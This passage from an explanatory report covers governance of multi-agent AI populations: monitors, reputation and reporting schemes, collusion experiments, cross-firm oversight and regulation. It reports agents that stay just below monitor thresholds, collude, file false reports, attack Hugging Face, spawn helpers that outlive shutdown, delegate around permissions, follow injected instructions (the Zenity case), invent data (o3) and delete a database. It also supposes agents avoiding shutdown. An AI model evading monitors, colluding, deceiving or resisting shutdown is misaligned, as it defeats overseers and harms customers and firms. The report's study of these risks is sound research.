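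Violations remained common. In a standard version of the resource game with 50 agents, the violation rate fell from 75.4 to 62.6 per cent. The benefit also shrank as the population grew. Without hostile agents, the relative reduction was about 21 per cent with 10 agents, 17 per cent with 50, 10 per cent with 100, 6 per cent with 200 and 1.5 per cent with 500. When 5 per cent of the agents were hostile, the reduction with 500 agents was 4.1 per cent. One possible reason is that the system acts on only the few most responsible agents after each alarm, and a few agents matter less in a larger population.

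Patches accounted for nearly all of the full system's effect. With patches alone, the violation rate among 50 agents was 62.7 per cent, almost the same as with the full system. With penalties alone it was 75.4 per cent, the same as with no intervention. This is hard to reconcile with Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are enough. A simple hard limit on requests prevented every violation, so a firm that can express a norm as a technical barrier should usually do that instead.

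These results are weak evidence about language-model agents in real use. The simulated agents chose numbers and learned by trial and error, and a program could recognise every violation by comparing a number with a limit. That check would not work for a leaked price. The theoretical guarantees also assume that agents change their behaviour gradually, but a company can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. Finally, patching an agent requires control over it, and the furniture maker doesn't control a sawmill's agent.

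### When agents learn what the indicator measures

An indicator becomes less reliable once agents or their operators have a reason to keep it low. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. In the example above, an agent that keeps the reading at 0.215 never sets off the alarm, because the detector responds only to readings above 0.22. The possible attackers Alqithami describes include agents that know the thresholds and stay just below them.

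Operators can also change an indicator's reading without reducing the harm. Suppose the furniture maker rewards its agents for keeping its share of every mill's output below 30 per cent. The agents could buy the rest of a mill's oak through a dealer, and the mill would still depend on the furniture maker just as much. Sellers trying to avoid an alarm for similar prices could add a few random pennies to theirs and still overcharge everyone.

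Measuring the harm as directly as possible helps. Adding random pennies to prices makes them look less alike, but it barely changes the gap between price and cost, which is what customers lose. Hochberg also proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that isn't used to train the model or choose which version to release. If the training monitor detects fewer breaches over time and the independent one doesn't, the agents have probably learned to evade the training monitor rather than to follow the rules.

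## Can agents keep one another to shared rules?

Human societies govern millions of people without monitoring every interaction, partly because people restrain one another. If agents did the same, each new agent would also monitor others, and oversight could grow with the population.

### What keeps people honest

Suppose a sawmill could gain €5,000 by selling a furniture maker cheap wood as oak. If the furniture maker brings the mill €3,000 of profit a year and would leave after a fraud, the mill loses more than it gains within two years. Other customers may hear about it, and a court can make the mill pay compensation. The owner therefore has reasons to be honest even if nobody inspects the wood. The internet relies on similar pressures. For example, email providers share lists of addresses that send spam and refuse mail from them.

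Repeated dealings, reputation and courts restrain people who will still be around later and have something to lose. A copy of a sales agent that handles one order and then stops has no future customers and no savings. Its operator has both, so these pressures can still work through the operator if others can identify the operator. But they may work too slowly, since an agent can cheat many customers before the first one complains.

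In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Agents trained to behave well could lose out to less scrupulous ones in the same way. Bariach and Law call this a "digital state of nature", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people live in constant strife unless they give up some freedom to a common power.

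The argument fits open settings best. When one company controls every agent, it already has the power Hobbes wanted a sovereign to have. OpenAI had that power over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't know what they were doing.

### Barriers, penalties and electronic institutions

Researchers designed rules for artificial agents for decades before language models. They distinguish regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, from enforcement, which detects and punishes it. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat this choice as part of the general problem of getting agents to comply. The furniture maker's €10,000 limit on orders is regimentation, while its norm against leaking prices needs enforcement.

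Regimentation can block an action but can't always prevent the situation the norm is meant to avoid, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out for physical systems. Suppose a marketplace bars any buyer from taking more than 30 per cent of a small mill's output. Its software can reject an order that would exceed the limit. But if the mill later loses another customer and cuts production, the buyer's share can rise above 30 per cent without a new order.

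An electronic institution combines both methods. It is software through which agents with different owners deal with one another, with a machine-readable list of roles and norms. In an electronic timber auction, for example, the software could discard any bid that arrives after closing time and fine a buyer that wins but doesn't pay. It doesn't need access to the agents' inner workings because it checks only their actions.

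### Finding a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a hundred or so robots that share a building but have different programmers. There could be too many encounters for the robots to negotiate each one or refer it to a central controller. A "social law" that every robot keeps to the right prevents all head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller. This is a major advantage in a large population because one rule covers every pair of robots, including pairs that have never met.

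Some laws that prevent collisions are much more efficient than others. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, one such law makes every robot follow the same winding loop through all 10,000 squares, so a robot that has just passed its destination needs almost 10,000 steps to get back. Shoham and Tennenholtz found another that gets each of up to 99 robots to its destination within 400 steps.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a law is useful if it always leaves each agent a way to reach its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can fail this test by being so loose that agents get in one another's way, or so strict that they can't do their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

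The difficulty of designing shared laws depends on how many states one agent can be in, not on the number of agents, so adding more robots of the same kind doesn't make the problem harder. Language-model agents have an enormous number of states, which does make it hard. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state splits into a few parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Designers also need to solve it only once, before the agents start work.

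*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) looks for the law with the fewest bans. In its example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three choose the same day. Banning one factory from dumping on each day, three bans in all, is enough to save the fish.

One ban is enough if the law only has to ensure that someone is responsible when the fish die. Suppose the law bans factory A from dumping on the first day. If all three factories dump on that day, A has broken the law. If all three dump on another day, B and C are responsible, because either could have prevented the harm by choosing the first day. A law like this could help when every company says it followed the rules, but it holds B and C responsible even if neither could have known the others' plans.

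Finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard even when each agent acts only once, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Fast methods can find a law that works, but that law may ban more than necessary. The number of possible outcomes also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Would agents punish one another?

Work on social laws usually assumed that agents would obey them. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objected that an agent may do better by breaking a law if everyone else obeys it. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the designer add agents built to punish offenders.

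In one example, two agents that both obey the law receive 2 each when they meet. An agent that breaks the law against an obedient one receives 10, which is 8 more than it would get by obeying. A punisher responds by breaking the law too, which leaves the offender with −5, or 7 less than it would get by obeying. If agents meet at random, deterring offenders would take more than eight punishers for every seven obedient agents, so more than half the population would have to be punishers. If a punisher could impose a loss of 70 instead of 7, about a tenth would be enough.

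The required share of punishers stays the same as the population grows, so the designer must keep adding them in proportion. In theory the punishers never have to act, because rational agents know they wouldn't gain by breaking the law.

Language models don't always respond to punishment as people do. Economists study the effects of punishment with public goods games, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a pool that benefits everyone. In human experiments summarised in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), punishment by other players sustained cooperation, and people chose to join groups that allowed it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but lowered language-model agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32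 tokens.

In the game used in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents must also spend one token for each unit of punishment they impose, while the whole group benefits from better behaviour. Each agent therefore has an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

### How a reporting scheme works

A platform can avoid this problem if agents report breaches and the platform carries out the punishment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with groups of 4 to 64 agents. In three simulations, agents marketed products on a social network, competed for chatbot users or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were "bad", meaning that the researchers had either trained them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or instructed them to win aggressively.

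On the social network, each agent sees the most popular posts from the previous round. If a post seems to break a norm, such as the ban on deceptive claims, the agent can report its author and give a reason. A small language model then checks the report by comparing the accused agent's recent actions with the norms. If it finds a clear breach, the platform removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on.

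Verification matters because bad agents made false reports to get rid of competitors, even when their training had nothing to do with reporting. On the social network and in the chatbot market, when the platform removed every accused agent without checking, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the specially trained bad agents mostly reported accurately, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

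Verifying reports improved the results in all twelve combinations of simulation and bad agent, but an agent whose false report failed could try again. Removing the accuser after a false report worked very well against agents told to abuse the system. But it punished honest mistakes, and in one case it was worse than removing agents at random.

The most dependable scheme gives each agent a reputation based on how accurately it reports other agents. If an agent has made v true reports and f false ones, the simplest version sets its reputation at (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), so a new agent starts at two thirds. The platform investigates an agent only when the reputations of its accusers add up to at least two thirds. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start an investigation, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to make the same accusation.

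An agent can exploit this version by mixing true reports with false ones. The improved version therefore makes each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, reputation changes like this:

| False reports | Reputation, simplest version | Reputation, escalating penalties | True reports needed to return to two thirds under escalating penalties |
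|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 36 |

The escalating version ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. In eight of them, it also needed less computing for verification than checking every report.

Ye and Steinhardt's platform pays for verification, and removal of an agent is permanent. A real marketplace would also need appeals, since the verifier is a small model that can make mistakes. The marketplace could suspend the accused agent first and let its operator submit records to a different model, then to a person. To pay for this, it could charge accusers a fee and refund it if the report is true. Funding the system from fines would be riskier, because the marketplace would profit from every conviction.

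False reports did not become significantly more common in the larger groups, which is encouraging, although 64 agents is still a small population. The greater weakness is that agents can report only what they notice and have little reason to report breaches that benefit them. Sellers that fix prices together, for example, gain by keeping quiet. None of the furniture maker's fifty timber agents would have seen anything wrong in the orders that made the small mill dependent.

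### Ostrom's principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations, often without much help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles found in the arrangements that lasted. Most are useful for agents too, but several need changes because an operator can copy or replace an agent at will.

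| Principle | How it applies to agents |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Works only if each agent has an identifiable operator |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Carries over, since a timber market and a clinic need different rules |
| Users can help to change the rules | Votes should go to principals, because a firm could start a thousand copies and outvote everyone |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Carries over, but a monitor built on the same model may share the agents' blind spots |
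| Penalties that start small and grow | Works only if all of an operator's copies share one record |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Carries over, and software can settle simple disputes in seconds |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Depends on the law, which limits what competitors may agree |
| Smaller organisations within larger ones | Carries over, with teams inside firms and firms inside marketplaces |

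If penalties start with a warning and each copy of an agent has its own record, a firm with fifty copies could get fifty warnings before it pays anything. It could also replace each warned copy with a new one that has a clean record.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* notes that Pitt and colleagues had turned Ostrom's principles into formal rules for electronic institutions by 2012. Their work shows that software can apply the principles, but it doesn't show that agents will cooperate as the villagers Ostrom studied did. Those communities had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the shared resource and usually expected their children to use it, whereas a temporary copy of an agent has no such stake.

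Ostrom also favoured polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities share the work. The furniture maker could govern its own agents, a marketplace could govern trades, and a regional timber association could limit how much anyone buys from a small mill. Each would have fewer interactions to oversee, and one might notice what another missed. But there can also be breaches that none of them is responsible for catching, such as a price leaked by email outside the marketplace.

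### A test of published penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published penalties could stop agents from colluding. Two agents ran competing companies in a Cournot market, where companies decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Both companies could sell the same two products. The agents couldn't message each other, but they could collude by dividing the products so that each company sold only one.

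The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. The third used a "governance graph", a public list of the states a company can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves it from one to another, and how it can return to good standing. Under the graph, one program checked the output figures for signs of collusion after each round, and another applied the listed penalties and recorded them. Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Companies could reduce a fine with credits earned by competing properly for two rounds. The agents received a notice of their status every round.

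| | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban barely helped, and agents running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion for all three models tested and for all three pairings of different models.

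The threat of penalties alone did not keep the companies to the rules. Brafman and Tennenholtz's rational agents would never have triggered a penalty, but the program warned or penalised at least one company in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The results may overstate how much competition improved. The program looked for specialisation and market dominance, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion, so agents could have improved their scores by avoiding whatever triggered a fine. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but this could reflect lower prices or the fines themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds and that markets with more than two companies need testing. The experiment is also evidence for a central enforcer with clear rules, rather than for agents that police one another.

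### Separating powers

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) argues that no single agent should plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. The proposal divides these powers as a constitution might. One branch sets the task and its limits, another does the work, and a third checks the result before anyone can use it. Disputes go to a separate judicial body. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, stores the rules and decisions. More than sixty specialised institutions run the system.

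The basic principle is sensible and doesn't require a blockchain. The furniture maker could have one agent choose a sawmill and another check the order against the firm's norms, with neither able to edit those norms. This would prevent an agent from quietly relaxing a rule that blocked what it was trying to do. But separate roles don't guarantee independent judgement, because agents that share a model may make the same mistake.

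Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined international payment but doesn't test it with competing agents. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and digital token are central to the proposal. The sixty institutions would therefore need much better evidence to adopt this design than to follow the simple advice to separate doing from checking.

### When the rule itself is bad

The main objection to letting agents enforce rules is that they can enforce a bad rule as effectively as a good one. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) cites an experiment in which even arbitrary norms improved cooperation among artificial agents. A group that cooperates well may therefore be following a useless or harmful rule. For example, sellers that punish anyone who undercuts an agreed price are enforcing a norm effectively, but their customers pay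 more as a result. Agents can also cooperate to do harm, as when some of those that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chances of success to help their peers.

A reputation system can make this worse. Suppose a marketplace's rules forbid undercutting, and one seller's agent reports the others for keeping prices high. The verifier compares the report with the rules, finds no breach and marks it as false. Because the system is designed to silence false accusers, three such reports lower the agent's reputation to 0.10, and the platform then mostly ignores the only agent that objected.

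Someone outside the group must therefore be able to change the rules without the agents' consent. This person or body needs to hear from people who are affected by the rules but have no agent in the group, such as customers or sawmill workers. It also needs evidence beyond the group's own reports, such as the gap between price and cost.

A published governance graph makes rule changes easier to examine, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. Outsiders can make bad rules too, so the people affected should be able to challenge a change. Frequent changes also make it harder for agents to rely on one another's behaviour.

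A firm that controls every agent can change the rules, but it may not want to. For example, a marketplace that takes a commission on every sale might earn more when prices are high, so its customers may need a regulator that can overrule it.

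## Who can govern agents that belong to different owners?

A marketplace can make rules for the agents that trade on it, and a regulator can overrule the marketplace. But a single purchase may involve several owners with no common authority. Each owner can then see and correct only part of what happens.

### One order and four owners

Suppose the furniture maker has promised its customers that its purchases won't cause old oaks to be felled, so its timber agent buys only from sawmills' existing stock. The agent sends a sawmill's sales agent an order with the quantity "40", meaning 40 boards. The mill sells oak by the cubic metre, so its agent reads the order as 40 cubic metres. The mill doesn't have that much in stock, so its agent orders logs from a forestry company's agent, which schedules the felling of some old oaks and books lorries through a haulier's agent. The mill will send its bill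 after delivery, so the furniture maker's payment software has nothing to check yet.

| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it | Who can repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timber agent orders "40" | Furniture maker | Furniture maker | Furniture maker, by correcting the order before the mill accepts |
| The mill's agent accepts 40 cubic metres | Sawmill (the furniture maker sees only an acceptance) | Sawmill | Both firms, by agreeing to cancel |
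| The forestry company fells the oaks | Sawmill and forestry company | Either, until the felling starts | Nobody |
| The haulier's agent reserves lorries | Forestry company and haulier | Either | Haulier, by releasing the lorries, perhaps for a fee |

Only the furniture maker made the promise, and it can't see what happens after the mill accepts. The forestry company could stop the felling but has no reason to, because selling oak is its business. A standard message format would not have helped, because both agents used the same field, each correctly by its own firm's conventions.

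Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes final, and that either principal then be able to cancel during a clearance period. If the mill's agent had been required to reply "40 cubic metres, from new felling", the furniture maker could have caught the mistake. But both firms would have to adopt the procedure, and the mill couldn't order any logs until the clearance period ended.

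### How control shrinks from one setting to the next

Reid and colleagues ask who can apply the available controls for each of their four governance practices: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. A firm can apply all the controls alone only under singular governance. Where several firms share rules, some controls work only if the firms agree to them or a platform provides them.

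| Practice | One owner | Several owners with shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One log of every agent's actions | Each firm signs its own log, and shared identifiers connect them | Works only for agents whose operators chose to adopt an identity standard |
| Authorisation | A fresh permission check before each sensitive action | The same, plus confirmation of terms and a clearance period | Limits on what the firm's own agents may spend or start |
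| Oversight | Reviewers can see and stop every agent | Shared monitoring of the whole population | Reviewers see only their own agents' side |
| Evaluation | Tests of the whole system before release | Joint tests by all the firms | Tests against simulated hostile agents |

Authorisation can fail even under one owner. An agent that lacks a permission may ask another agent that has it to act for it, and language models tend to treat such requests as legitimate. An agent may also start helpers that keep running after the owner has shut it down. The owner can deal with both problems by checking permissions again at each step and making a shutdown apply to the helpers too.

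Mistakes are harder to reverse once another firm has relied on them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could cancel if the seller were another of its departments, but because the seller is another firm, it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

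Reid and colleagues describe two opposite strategies for open settings. A firm can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, so that a hostile stranger has little to exploit. Or it can keep a versatile agent and rely on voluntary standards for identifying and checking other agents. They consider much of the infrastructure for the second strategy immature, which makes the narrow agent the safer choice for now.

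### Gaps that no existing actor can fill

Nobody can issue and withdraw identities for all agents on the open internet. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. A reputation system that counts each agent as an independent source would therefore be easy to manipulate. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free, automated certificates, but no organisation has both the standing and the money to do this for agents. Withdrawing an identity is also hard, because someone would have to notify everyone who might still trust it.

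Nobody can halt a failure that spreads across platforms, either. Suppose an attacker corrupts a translation tool that agents at dozens of firms use. Each firm can disconnect its own agents, and the tool's publisher can withdraw it, but no single operator can stop the attacker's instructions once they have reached other firms' agents. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business in an emergency.

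A marketplace operator can monitor for agents whose influence is growing dangerously, but no operator mediates all interactions between participants on the open internet. If agents learned to copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, nobody would have the authority to stop them everywhere, and their original owner could only have set limits beforehand.

These gaps need different remedies. A standards body with government funding could probably issue identities without new legal powers, but an emergency halt across several companies would need legal authority or prior consent. Some of the dangers are speculative, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure on a large scale. They identify these gaps for policymakers but make no policy recommendations, and the study doesn't commit the Australian government to anything.

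### What official texts ask for

In May 2026, an international AI safety meeting in Singapore led to ten principles for managing agents. One of them, multi-agent stability, means that a system should withstand failures that come from interactions, such as feedback loops and spreading errors. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work, and organisations that use agents should test them together even if each has passed its own tests. Controls for the whole system are a "shared responsibility". This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of the four firms in the oak order should pay for these controls or run them.

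The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, assesses evidence for policymakers but does not set rules. According to Reid and colleagues, it finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add risks.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, offers more practical guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reached version 1.5 in May. Under the original version, organisations should test the whole multi-agent system before release, according to *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update added case studies on multi-agent systems and on third-party agents.

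The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked companies for evidence about agent security, with threats from multi-agent systems as a separate topic. Google and Anthropic replied in March 2026. NIST plans to publish security controls that cover multi-agent systems. In May, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned about failures that spread between agents.

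The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Ordinary timber purchases are not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the oak order.

Companies do not yet have to comply, even for high-risk uses. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026 that postponed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human-oversight duties unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The new deadline still stood at the end of November (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

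Suppose that, after this date, a bank's agent decides on a loan by negotiating with the borrower's agent and consulting a credit-rating company's agent. Someone at the bank must be able to override the bank's agent. That person has no power over the other two agents, and may not be able to tell whether they have misled the bank's agent.

The Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026 and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They protect a human buyer who writes to a sawmill's sales agent, but they don't clearly require that agent to identify itself to another agent.

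Another European text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, does mention interactions. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of these interactions.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Does it cover interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent stability principle | No | Developers and users of agents | Yes, including between companies |
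| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Policymakers | Yes, as a risk |
| IMDA's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes, including some third-party agents |
| NIST's work on agents | No, for private companies | Developers and users of agents | Yes, but the controls are still in preparation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 for most high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Not separately, since the duty applies to each system |
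| EU Code of Practice | No, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Yes, as a risk that developers should reduce |

As of December 2026, none of these texts gives anyone authority over a group of agents with different owners. Older laws on contracts, competition and product safety still apply to the companies behind the agents, but Reid and colleagues note that lawyers and regulators have yet to work out how to apply many general legal principles to what agents do.

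### Four ways to share oversight

**Platform rules** are the easiest to introduce, because a marketplace can refuse entry to anyone who rejects them. It can require standard units, impose clearance periods and suspend agents that cause trouble. Traders pay fees for this, and their deals take longer. They may reject the rules if the platform also sells its own goods, since it could use their records to compete with them. They may also object to secret rules. Reid and colleagues want the thresholds that trigger an automatic halt to be secret, so that agents can't stay just below them, but a trader can't easily challenge a suspension without knowing what caused it.

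A platform's operator cannot see what agents do on other platforms. The security company Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions could make an agent open a new chat channel and take orders from an attacker there. An operator can also remove an agent only from its own platform. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and four agents then spent four days looking for the contents, though people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. The operator banned o3 after it had given false information for months, but could do nothing about copies of o3 elsewhere.

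**Common incident reporting** would let firms learn from one another's failures. Public databases mostly record harms that have already made the news, such as a coding agent's deletion of a company's live database. Firms rarely publish the subtler failures they find internally, because a report can damage their reputation or help someone sue them. Suppose a report would cost a firm €30,000 in lost business but save each of 50 other firms €10,000. Together the firms would gain €470,000, but the reporting firm would lose money. Confidential reports to a neutral body would reduce that loss, but they would still miss harms that no firm notices and harms that firms profit from, such as matching prices.

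**Joint testing before connection** could have exposed the confusion over boards and cubic metres if the tests had included an order without units. The number of tests depends on how often agents change. If 20 firms each update their agent once a month and retest it with the other 19, they need 380 tests a month. With 1,000 firms, they would need 999,000. A platform could instead test each updated agent against a fixed set of sample agents. This would take only 1,000 sessions a month but would miss problems that arise between two particular firms.

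Firms also have a commercial reason to refuse joint tests. A buyer could run thousands of trial negotiations with a sawmill's agent to learn the lowest price it will accept. To prevent this, the platform could run the tests itself and publish only whether an agent passed. But passing would be weak evidence if the agent behaves differently once real money is involved.

**A regulator with access to several firms' records** could find patterns that no single firm can see. German petrol stations, for example, must already report their prices to the competition authority. Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that profit margins in this market rose by roughly 36 per cent where two or three competitors adopted pricing software. The programs could not exchange messages, so the evidence had to come from comparing prices across stations. They were not language models, but a regulator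 could look for the same pattern among sales agents.

Reading messages as well as prices would cost the regulator more, though perhaps not prohibitively. At the earlier estimate of $250 for a small model to check a million actions, checking 100 firms with a million actions a day each would cost about $9 million a year, not counting staff to investigate alerts. Firms would object because their logs contain trade secrets, and one break-in at the regulator could expose them all. Firms could instead keep the logs themselves and release them only after an alarm, but then the regulator would need summary figures to know when to ask. The regulator would also miss agents abroad and conversations that nobody recorded.

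A trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, shows that firms can sometimes pool information without a regulator. In 2025, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customers' data. The banks had a common interest in detecting fraud because they all lose money to it, but sellers that profit from high prices have no such interest in detecting collusion.

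### Are contracts, insurance and standards enough?

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that agents, like ships, need public oversight. Ships broadcast their identity and position, follow common navigation rules and operate under international law. The two propose registries and unique identifiers for AI systems, central incident reporting and international agreements that cover multi-agent systems. Davenport makes a more drastic case for binding rules, proposing to outlaw swarms.

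The comparison with ships probably understates the need for enforcement, because every captain wants to avoid a collision, whereas a seller can profit from collusion. Like the careful captains in Bariach and Law's fishing example, firms that hold back voluntarily may lose out to those that don't. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared framework to enforce limits on the use of common resources.

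Those who expect voluntary arrangements to suffice can point to progress. Mastercard launched a system in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. The private standard AIUC-1 requires detailed logs of what agents do. Let's Encrypt became nearly universal because it was free and useful, even though no law required websites to use it. Contracts can also change faster than laws, and the firms that write them usually know more about their trade than legislators do.

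The EU's experience gives some support to this view. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent changes only postponed the problem. This criticism concerns the Act in general, not rules for groups of agents, but a law that takes effect years after its adoption may not suit the agents then in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

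Insurance could encourage firms to be careful without detailed laws, since insurers can charge more to firms that keep poor records. But insurers need data on past losses, which firms are reluctant to share. They also rely on claims being roughly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing €1 million. It expects to pay about €10 million a year, but if a model that all the firms use failed everywhere at once, it would owe €1 billion, which it may be unable to pay.

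The strength of each side's case depends largely on who is harmed. The furniture maker and the sawmill can agree on units, clearance periods and compensation without a new law, because both want the right wood to arrive. Customers who pay inflated prices have no part in the sellers' agreements, and neither does a small mill that several buyers' agents abandon on the same day. Voluntary rules are least likely to protect these outsiders, because the firms that would have to accept the rules may benefit from the harm.

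A law could therefore require only that operators identify themselves, report serious incidents confidentially and open their records to a regulator when there are signs of harm to outsiders. Contracts could cover the rest. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build before large populations of agents depend on other arrangements, which is a reason to introduce these basic duties soon. Such a law would not reach every operator abroad, so firms would still have to treat unidentified agents with suspicion.
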